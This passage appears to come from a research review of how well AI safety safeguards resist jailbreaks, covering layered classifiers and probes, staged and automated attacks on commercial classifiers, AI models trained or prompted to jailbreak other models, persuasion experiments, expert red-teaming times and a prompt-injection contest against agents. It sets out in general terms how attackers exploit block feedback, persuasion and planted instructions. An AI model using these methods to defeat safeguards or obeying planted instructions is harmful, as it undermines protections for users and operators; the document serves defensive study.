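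Testing only for "universal" jailbreaks also leaves out narrower ones, which can be enough for a user who wants one dangerous answer rather than eight. Willison noted that in June 2026 Anthropic described the jailbreak that had prompted the US government's response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

Google has developed similar probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports better accuracy than language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team lowered the error rate further by relying on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sending the uncertain 8 per cent of cases to a larger model, though the error bars are wide. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), by contrast, describes probes used alone as generally less accurate than language-model classifiers, which is why developers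 often pair the two. It adds that accuracy is especially hard to achieve in computer security, where legitimate defence and forbidden attack can look almost the same.

### Do the layers fail independently?

Developers often explain defence in depth with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) puts the idea, an accident happens only if the holes line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the arithmetic behind the picture. If layer i misses a share mᵢ of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

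m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

Three layers that each miss 5 per cent of attacks would together miss one in 8,000 if they failed independently, but there are two reasons to doubt that they do.

Some attacks are hard for every layer. Suppose nine attacks in ten are easy and every layer catches them, while each layer misses half of the rest. Each layer still misses 5 per cent of all attacks. But all three miss one in eight of the hard attacks, so one attack in 80 gets through, a hundred times as many as the formula predicts. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) traces this point to work on software reliability by Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately developed programs fail together.

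Anthropic's first-generation results illustrate why developers can't calculate a layered system's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of its separate layers. On a sample of prompts from the red-teaming programme, attacks succeeded 14 per cent of the time against Claude with refusal training alone, 2 per cent with an input classifier added and 0.5 per cent with both input and output classifiers. The output classifier therefore let through a quarter of the attacks that had passed the earlier layers. It would probably have missed a smaller share of attacks in general, because the ones that reached it had already evaded the other defences. The 0.5 per cent figure was measured directly on the full system, so it doesn't depend on assuming that the layers fail independently.

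Refusal training contributed little in that test, since even a model without it gave detailed answers only 16 per cent of the time. To get past the classifiers, the red-teamers had often altered the questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful.

Layers of screening may be less redundant if they use different information. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, and used less compute. This is good evidence that probes add information external classifiers lack, although the test used saved attacks that nobody had adapted to the combination.

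In a cascade, the second classifier receives only the exchanges that the first one flags, so it can't catch an attack that the first one misses. If the first stage misses 2 per cent of attacks and the second misses 3 per cent of those it receives, the cascade misses about 4.9 per cent, more than either stage alone. Two layers with the same error rates, each able to block an attack independently, would miss 0.06 per cent. Cascades save money and reduce false positives, but they depend on the first stage to flag attacks, so Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

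The other reason to doubt the formula is that an attacker may be able to work on the layers one at a time. Suppose a new attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each of two layers, independently. An attacker who learns only that the whole attempt failed needs about a million attempts on average. One who can tell which layer blocked it, and can keep what already works against the first layer while working on the second, needs about 2,000. The effort is then closer to a sum than a product:

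1/m₁ + 1/m₂ instead of 1/(m₁ × m₂).

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens in practice. The researchers came from FAR.AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They built their own pipeline from open-weight models, with an input classifier and an output classifier guarding a model with 14 billion parameters. They set the thresholds strictly enough to refuse 15 per cent of harmless requests, a setting they call impractical and favourable to the defender.

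Three existing attacks never succeeded against the best version of this pipeline on a set of clearly dangerous requests. An attack that targeted the layers one at a time succeeded on 71 per cent of those requests, with up to 40 attempts per request. The attacker could not inspect the classifiers but could tell which component had blocked each attempt. Developing the attack took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which would cost about $1,500 at $3 an hour.

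The team also tested an attacker who developed the method on a separate pipeline before attacking the target. The attack succeeded on 33 per cent of requests and took 15 processor-hours. The team chose the most promising candidates by testing them on the target's individual components, so an attacker without that access might do worse.

McKenzie and colleagues still conclude that layered safeguards help. The best existing attack succeeded more often against the unguarded model than their staged attack did against the pipeline, and it failed completely once the classifiers were added. But the experiment shows that blocking that attack doesn't mean the pipeline will stop an attacker who adapts. It doesn't measure the success rate against commercial systems, which have stronger classifiers and check answers as they appear. Such checking would have defeated the version of the staged attack developed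 on other systems. The team does report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by working through them one component at a time.

Most of the proposed fixes withhold information from attackers. Developers can make all refusals look the same, regardless of which component blocked the request. At the time, Claude Opus 4's API disclosed this. They can also run every request through all the stages so that response times don't reveal which one blocked it. Finally, they can avoid publishing their classifiers or closely related models, and train the classifiers on private data so that an attacker's substitute classifier resembles them less.

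McKenzie and colleagues deliberately kept the user's request from the output classifier, because text that fools one classifier might also fool another that reads it. Anthropic's exchange classifier, by contrast, gives up some of that separation so that it can judge outputs in context. The red-teaming counts suggest that the added context helped Anthropic's classifiers more than the reduced separation hurt them.

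Extra layers also add false positives. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured several open safeguards on 100 harmless prompts. The unguarded model refused 8 per cent. The refusal rate was 26 per cent with a separate guard model and 39 per cent with a prompt that encouraged refusal, even though that prompt blocked nothing directly. If the safeguards in one combination had refused independently, 81 per cent of the harmless prompts would have gone unanswered. Overlapping errors are helpful here because they mean fewer harmless requests are blocked in total.

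Researchers have not settled how strongly the failures of different layers are linked in general. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes an earlier study of seven safeguards around one open-weight model, in which the pair of safeguards that stood out depended on how the results were labelled. The researchers behind that study concluded that their data couldn't identify the cause. A developer can avoid the question by attacking the assembled system and measuring how often it fails.

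### An automated attack on deployed classifiers

Until 2026, all publicly known successful attacks on Anthropic's classifiers were carried out by skilled people. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) showed that a program could defeat them by learning only whether each query had been blocked. The researchers, from UK AISI and the University of Oxford, had the same access as ordinary customers to two commercial systems.

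The attack needed about 660,000 queries and $330 against the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against the input classifier guarding GPT-5. The jailbreaks it found also worked on biology questions that the program had not used during its search. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its standard for a universal jailbreak and said it knew of no earlier fully automated attack on these classifiers by someone with so little access.

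The team scored each answer by the share of specific technical details it contained. Without the attack, both systems scored zero.

| System | Average score of the answers received | Best score in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, with basic re-prompting | 68% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% |

These scores measure detail, so they aren't comparable with the share of requests on which STACK succeeded. The averages leave out every query that the system blocked or the model refused, and they fall if those count as zero. For an attacker who can keep trying, the best score in 50 tries is more relevant than the average.

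The reported cost covers only the queries, not the researchers' time. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method, and UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The program attacked only the classifiers, so the team got past the main model's refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had already found. The institute says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

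The accounts were also exempt from bans, which may be the most important limit. The search triggered a very large number of blocks, and a normal account would probably have been banned. The attack shows that the classifiers' blocking alone would not stop a skilled team whose accounts stayed open. It doesn't show that the classifiers failed at their intended purpose, because, as Davies and colleagues point out, Anthropic designed them to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets.

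The attack on Anthropic's system took place on November 27, 2025, four days before the shadow deployment of the probe-based version began. Anthropic's later analysis contrasts probes with the text-based classifiers that the attack had beaten. The attack therefore almost certainly targeted an earlier generation, and its success doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the new one. But the 198,000 red-team attempts on the new system are fewer than a third of the queries that this one automated search used, so they are weak evidence of how it would hold up against a similar search.

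Both companies reproduced the attack before publication and developed countermeasures. Anthropic's preliminary analysis found three that may help. Probes may resist this kind of search better than classifiers that read text, and training a classifier on successful attacks may help it recognise new ones. Sending each query at random to one of two similar classifiers may also help, even if each is vulnerable by itself, because the attacker gets a less consistent signal to learn from. Anthropic argues more generally that internal activations are hard for an attacker to manipulate, but McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers got past monitors that read activations.

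UK AISI doubts that better classifiers will be enough and recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries and accounts. A search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries is more conspicuous than any single query in it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies attempts to copy a model through its answers, also recommends batch-level monitoring but finds the method immature. It concludes from the available reports that current monitoring probably detects these attempts only afterwards, and that attackers already spread their queries over many accounts in different places.

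Monitoring would also be less effective against an attacker who develops the attack on a separate pipeline. The version of STACK developed this way needed only 40 queries to the target for each request, few enough to pass for ordinary use. It succeeded less than half as often as the version developed directly on the target, and McKenzie and colleagues expect it to fail against classifiers that check answers as they are generated. An attacker who wants to avoid detection therefore needs a good imitation of the developer's classifiers, so the developer has a reason to keep the classifiers and their training data private.

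## Experiments with AI models as attackers and persuaders

Anyone can use a new AI model to attack an older one, so a safeguard that resists today's attackers may face much better attackers within a year. But newer models may also be harder to attack. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have run the same attacks with attackers and targets of many strengths.

### Attackers and targets of different ability

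*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The attackers were open-weight models that the team had retrained not to refuse. Each attacker used existing jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and the team kept the best method's result for each pair.

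The team measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. If the attacker answers a share a of the questions correctly and the target a share t, the capability gap between them is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For a typical target, the share S of requests that an attacker unlocked followed

logit(S) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

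By this formula, an attacker with the same exam score as its target unlocks about 31 per cent of requests. An attacker that scores 80 per cent unlocks about 71 per cent against a target that scores 60 per cent, and about 8 per cent if the scores are swapped. S depends only on the gap between the two scores on the logit scale, so it stays the same if both sides improve equally on that scale.

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them, and that each strong open-weight release will endanger models already in use. They reach the first conclusion by treating a human expert as a model with an exam score of 89.8 per cent, but real experts carry lessons from one attack to the next, which the tested methods did not do. Applying their formula to strong attackers is also an extrapolation, because the best attacker in the study scored about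 62 per cent, lower than every leading commercial target.

Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, probably because Meta had given them unusually heavy safety training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. A developer can therefore make a model more resistant without making it more capable, though the Llama 2 models were also known for refusing harmless requests.

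General ability is also an imperfect measure of skill at attacking. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four reasoning models to persuade nine target models to answer 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations. DeepSeek-R1 got a maximally harmful answer from at least one target on 90 per cent of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 13 per cent. Qwen3 often disclosed its strategy to the target or switched from attacking to defending.

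The paper's overall success rate of 97 per cent means that, for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings succeeded. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximally harmful answer to 63 of the requests under at least one attacker, but Claude 4 Sonnet did so for only two. Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which models that reason better also become better at undoing the safeguards of other models. Direct requests almost never worked and the attackers did far better, but the difference among targets suggests that developers can offset much of the attackers' gain.

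### A comparison on current models

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made a similar comparison in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, using prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. The attacker was a group of 16 agents running the same model, and the agents could share notes and look up one another's best results. They wrote text for a tool result that the target would read, to try to make it take an action unrelated to its user's request. The team ran the Gemini models without classifiers or other outside defences. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which attackers who could not read the target's reasoning succeeded within 150 attempts.

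| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

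The three Flash models were about equally good attackers, and Gemini 4 Argon, the most capable of the four, was much better. More capable Gemini models were also better defenders. When each model attacked itself, the success rate fell from 83 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 13 per cent for Argon, so on this evidence Google's defences improved faster than its models' skill at attacking. But ability alone does not make a model resistant. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash do well on standard tests of ability but resisted almost no attacks.

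The results for Argon as a target show the danger of testing with weak attackers. The first three attackers each failed in all 100 scenarios, which by the 3/n rule puts each one's true success rate below about 3 per cent. The fourth attacker succeeded in 13 per cent of scenarios, and in 34 per cent when it could use its full budget of 320 attempts.

Argon also did better with experience. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it succeeded in 65 per cent of scenarios when it started with no stored strategies and could not save any, and in 95 per cent when it could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios.

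The planted actions were mostly harmless, such as logging a health reading for a user who had asked to book a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to test whether a model respects the source of an instruction, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might refuse a planted instruction to steal data even if it would follow a harmless one, so these rates probably overstate the risk of serious harm. In a smaller test with malicious goals and Google's outside defences switched on, GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. That test differed from the main one in too many ways to show how much the outside defences contributed.

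### Attackers trained to attack

A developer can also train a model specifically to attack. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites trained attackers with only a billion parameters that broke much larger models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the largest such effort, by OpenAI, in *GPT-Red*. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker when an attack worked. It trained a varied group of defending models at the same time, rewarding them when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

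The team compared attackers on scenarios from a 2025 public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did better when it could test its attacks first, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 share the same starting point, so general ability can't explain the gap between them. The two performed similarly on the easier of ten data-theft tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

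OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In one exercise with scenarios outside the training data, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4 per cent, averaged over attempts. OpenAI also tested the model on other held-back attacks and settings, chosen partly because the attacks had worked before, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the attacks. Its resistance carried over to new attacks, but unevenly. In the Trajectory Labs test of Auto Mode, attacks developed against a Claude model succeeded 19 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI and Trajectory Labs tests differ, but the results of both fit the view that training against one attacker protects best against that attacker.

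### Learning from refusals

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacking model gains from retrying. Each of the 21 scenarios gave the target a job, such as answering support tickets without revealing a code, and the attacker controlled one piece of the text the target read. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests. After a failed attempt, the attacker could read the target's reply and try again, for up to 15 rounds. The target started each round with no memory of the earlier ones.

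When only the first round counted, attackers succeeded in none of the contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and in 1 per cent of those against Gemini. When all 15 rounds counted, they succeeded in 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 per cent. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published with the machine-learning conference ICML gives a range of 8.3 to 19.0 per cent, which the revised paper lowers slightly.)

These totals don't prove that the attackers learned anything. A fixed 1 per cent chance of success in each of 15 independent rounds would give a 14 per cent chance of at least one success. The team had also revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which accounts for some of the difference. A separate control on three scenarios gives better evidence of learning. Attackers that could read their earlier attempts and the target's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests,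 while attackers with the same number of attempts but no such record succeeded in none.

Memory helped the target too. In three scenarios, an Opus attacker's success rate fell from 57.4 to 31.5 per cent when the target could see the earlier rounds. An attacker can avoid this by opening a new session for each round, unless the operator links the sessions.

The models also have specific weaknesses that the averages don't show. In 60 follow-up contests per model, Opus revealed a protected password in 30, GPT-5.4 in six and Gemini in three. A forged reviewer's score deceived Gemini in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. Sequences of inputs that had beaten one model worked again on that model 67 per cent of the time, but on the other models only 12 per cent of the time. An attacker who can find out which model is running and what it is bad at will therefore do much better than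 the average suggests.

### Three Claude models under the same attacks

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The attacker, an open-weight model without refusals, had only an ordinary customer's access to the targets. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. For tree search and persuasion, each of the 7,826 harmful requests counts as one attempt.

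| Attack | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Writes several versions, drops the weak ones and develops the rest | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting | Revises a prompt after each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | Rewords the request once, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static disguises | Applies fixed changes, such as an encoding | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

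The figures for repeated rewriting cover only some subjects, and the subjects differ by model. Successful attacks usually worked early, and about half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step.

An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. Google's judge confirmed 20 per cent of the candidates, and the others confirmed between 58 and 67 per cent. An attempt therefore usually succeeded only if all four of the other judges rated the answer harmful. Fable 5 did best at every threshold. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 only when at least three judges had to agree.

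Automated judges can distort such comparisons. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a judge that misclassified one model's neatly structured refusals as compliance, which made that model look weaker than it was. Franco has read only a small sample of the answers that all five judges labeled harmful. About a fifth of these opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing but generally went on to supply what the attacker wanted, so he agreed with the judges.

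Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst, partly because it answered more often. Fable 5 gave empty replies, which can't be harmful, to 44 per cent of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, and Fable 5.1 to 24 per cent. Among the attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded 9.7 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1 per cent against Fable 5.1. If Fable 5 had answered as often as Fable 5.1, and failed at its usual rate on the extra prompts, tree search would have succeeded against it in about 7.1 per cent of all attempts. The difference in answer rates therefore accounts for a little over half of the gap between the two models.

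It accounts for almost none of the difference in persuasion, where the rates among answered prompts were 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. Fable 5.1 seems to have been much more willing to accept a plausible professional reason. Attacks on it succeeded most often on psychological manipulation (46 per cent of attempts) and white-collar crime (32 per cent), which fits this explanation because researchers and compliance staff have good reason to ask about these subjects. Training a model to refuse fewer honest users could have this side effect, but Franco had no information about how Anthropic trained Fable 5.1.

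The change of attacker is another possible reason. Franco attacked the first two models with a version of Qwen3, and Fable 5.1 some months later with the newer Qwen3.8. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the success rates by a similar factor. That is doubtful, because one-shot persuasion depends on a single draft, whereas tree search gives a weaker writer several chances to recover from a poor one. A better writer might therefore gain most on persuasion. However, tree search succeeded about half as often on child-safety requests against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, which a stronger attacker would not cause. That decline is probably real, but its size will remain uncertain until someone runs the newer attacker against Fable 5.

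The comparison also depends on whether Anthropic's classifiers were running. Franco reached the models through a hosted gateway and did not set out to test production safeguards such as output filters. But *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among the models that include classifiers. It says that if a classifier blocks a request before the model produces any output, the reply is empty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators of Fable 5 encountered these blocks when using Anthropic's programming interface. The classifiers therefore probably caused many of the empty replies.

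Opus 4.8 isn't on Anthropic's list, and it left only 9 per cent of attempts unanswered. Those empty replies must have had other causes. The pattern is the same in cybersecurity, one of the classifiers' named subjects, where success rates were 9.2 per cent for Opus 4.8, 0.3 per cent for Fable 5 and 1.2 per cent for Fable 5.1. So the Fable figures probably describe models with classifiers, and the Opus figures describe a model with refusal training alone. That makes Fable 5.1's weakness to persuasion more serious, because the classifiers did not make up for it.

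### What persuasion changes

A model can't check most of what a user tells it. It has to infer from the text who is asking and what they want the answer for, and that inference affects whether it helps. Persuasion changes the inference while leaving the consequences of the answer as they were. If a user claims to have a legitimate purpose, Bayes' rule gives the new odds that they do:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim | legitimate) / P(claim | malicious).

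Suppose 90 per cent of locksmiths who ask a model how to open a certain lock mention their trade, and 10 per cent of burglars who ask pretend to be locksmiths. The claim then multiplies the odds of a legitimate purpose by nine, so the model is right to give it weight. If burglars discover that the claim works and 90 per cent of them start making it, the factor falls to one. The claim is then no longer evidence of a legitimate purpose, but a model trained on the earlier conversations will still give it weight.

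A model that ignored all such statements would be safe from false ones, but much less useful. Someone who asks how much of a poison is dangerous may explain that their dog has just eaten some, and the explanation should change the answer. Users also correct models' mistakes, and a model that can't accept a sound argument will keep making those mistakes. To train a model to resist persuasion, a developer therefore needs examples of both harmful requests with attractive arguments, which the model should reject, and legitimate requests with good reasons, which it should accept.

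*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents affect one another, classes flattery, time pressure and claims that everyone else is doing the same as persuasion, and threats as coercion. It does not count plain factual argument or accurate citation of rules or evidence as persuasion. This distinction is sensible, but a model can apply it only if it can check the facts.

A simpler rule works in some cases. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the target's instructions, telling it to prefer the main task description when later additions contradict it. In two scenarios built on false authority, successful attacks fell from 23 of 90 to none. In the password scenario they stayed at 18 of 45, because that attack didn't depend on a conflict between instructions. A target that follows the new rule will also ignore genuine corrections added later, a drawback that counting successful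 attacks doesn't measure.

### Controlled experiments on persuasion

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues conducted the first large study of this kind, training a language model to reword harmful requests using persuasion techniques known from human communication. Franco's one-shot persuasion attack is based on their method. A high success rate for such rewording doesn't show how much the persuasion itself contributes, because the new wording may also be longer, vaguer or less alarming.

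In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion principles described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team, on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. Across 28,000 conversations, the model fulfilled 72 per cent of objectionable requests when the prompts used these principles and 33 per cent when similar prompts did not. The model had no reasoning step, and some of the requests were mild, such as asking it to insult the user.

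The team's follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making one of six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. The team ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent.

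| Principle | What the prompt adds | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Agreement to an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity or family tie | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A suggestion that others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A respected expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
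| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 24% | 31% |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the effect is not specific to one company's training. The reasoning step protected the models only partially. Models sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was flattering them, and the increase was smaller than in the 2025 study, although both the models and the requests had changed.

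The team chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, because persuasion can't have a measurable effect on a request that a model always refuses. The percentages therefore do not apply to harmful requests in general. Commitment accounts for a third of the total increase, and without it the average rise is about 12 percentage points.

In the column without persuasion, compliance ranged from 19 to 57 per cent, although none of those prompts used the principle under test. Ordinary differences in how a conversation presents a request therefore changed compliance more than most of the principles did. An attacker who tries many presentations, as tree search does, can exploit those differences without using any theory of persuasion.

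Meincke and colleagues suggest that models absorb human social patterns from their training text, and that human raters reinforce these patterns by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. They call the result "parahuman". The resemblance to people has limits. People are more likely to grant a moderate request after refusing a larger one from the same person. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the original field experiment, in which this technique raised agreement from 17 to 50 per cent. In the work on models that it reviews, such retreats rank among the weakest strategies, while gradual escalation from harmless to harmful requests reached average success rates of 84 to 94 per cent.

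A simpler account would explain both results. A language model tends to continue in the manner of the conversation so far, as in Wolf and colleagues' analysis, where its earlier replies are evidence about how it will behave next. Once it has helped or refused, it is more likely to do the same again. Jain and colleagues' finding that memory protects a target fits this account, since most of what the target remembered was its own resistance. If the account is right, an operator can reduce the risk from gradual escalation by having a classifier judge both the whole exchange and the latest request without the friendly history that precedes it.

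### Attackers stronger than any yet tested

Experiments can only test attackers that already exist, and a failed attack by today's best model does not mean its successor will fail. Gemini 4 Argon broke a target in 13 per cent of scenarios, after three weaker models had failed in all of them under the same conditions. But Argon was also a much better defender than the earlier Gemini models, so the same data give no reason to think that attackers must eventually win.

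How well a model can be protected depends largely on whether its developer or its attackers have the stronger model first. A developer can attack its next model with its best internal attacker before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and can keep updating a hosted model afterwards. The prospects are worse for a model that stays in use unchanged, such as a downloaded open-weight model or an agent that a company built and never updated. Its attackers improve every few months, so the capability gap in Panfilov and colleagues' formula grows only in the attackers' favor.

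When a guarded model is itself the attacker, it is as capable as the main model, whose refusal training has to contain it, and usually more capable than the smaller classifiers that run alongside. The closest measurement here comes from Argon's attacks on a copy of itself, which succeeded in 13 to 34 per cent of scenarios, depending on the budget. However, those attacks involved planted instructions, and none of these studies set a model against its own classifiers.

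Nearly all the successful attackers had feedback, which a developer can restrict however capable the attacker is. In Jain and colleagues' control, attackers without a record of earlier replies never succeeded. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash broke Argon in 8 per cent of scenarios when it could read Argon's reasoning and in none when it couldn't. Hiding the reasoning protected weaker targets much less, and when the target was Gemini 3.6 Flash, the success rate fell only from 91 to 89 per cent. A much stronger attacker might likewise need less feedback, or might practise on a similar model of its own.

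## Expert red-teaming and public contests: how the effort needed has changed

The best evidence for model-level safeguards comes from professional red-teamers. UK AISI has tested leading AI models since November 2023, often in partnership with their developers, and it records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. For the best-defended models, that time has risen from minutes to hours.

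### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

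Davies (2025) gives more times in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute. The table combines the two sources.

| What differs | Easier to break | Harder to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Subject, on the same model | 10 minutes (other harms) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 30 |
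| Developer, among recent models (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | About 10 |

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the 40-fold rise as a change "between model generations", which suggests a more general trend than two systems can establish. On a single model, the effort needed varied from one subject to another by almost as much as it rose over those six months. The times also depend on what attackers already know. The first system took only 10 minutes to break because someone else had already found the jailbreak. Similarly, a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop may take the next person only minutes to apply, unless the developer fixes it first.

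AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to find one. Davies said that attackers had responded to each improvement with more sophisticated methods, and that developers were still a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. He attributes the progress mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to more intelligent models. Protection is so uneven because investing in safeguards for biology doesn't automatically protect anything else.

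The institute argues that even imperfect safeguards can give governments and companies time to prepare for a dangerous capability. It calls the period between the capability's discovery and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by four to eight months, so good safeguards on hosted models could provide a buffer of about that length. But they would delay only people who can't break them, and a safeguard that takes seven hours to break would do little to stop a determined expert.

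### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

Public contests involve many more attackers and models, though with less expertise per attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI and UK AISI, describes one that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 leading models. The agents did simulated jobs in 44 scenarios, and participants tried to make them break their operators' rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

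Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4 per cent, succeeded. They broke every model on every type of behaviour they targeted. The paper's success rates are higher because they count user sessions instead of attempts. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions, and attacks planted in outside material succeeded in 27.1 per cent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2 per cent of sessions and planted attacks in 36.8 per cent.

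The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attempt per behaviour succeeded for 20 to 60 per cent of behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded for nearly all of them on most models. Although this static test used a fixed set of attacks, it was severe because skilled people had just developed them against similar models. Static tests tend to become easier as the attacks age and developers train against them, so the organisers planned to keep the attacks private and update them through new contests.

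Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did better than earlier models in Gray Swan's 2026 tests. Those tests don't measure exactly what the 2025 contest measured, but models from the best-defended companies have clearly become more resistant to planted instructions.

Larger models were not reliably more robust in 2025. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust, while o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness. Across 19 models, scores on a test of graduate-level science explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This is good evidence that capability alone doesn't make a model secure, but weaker evidence that capability doesn't help, because with so few models the true share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 45 per cent. Extra reasoning time helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and barely affected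 o3-mini.

### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

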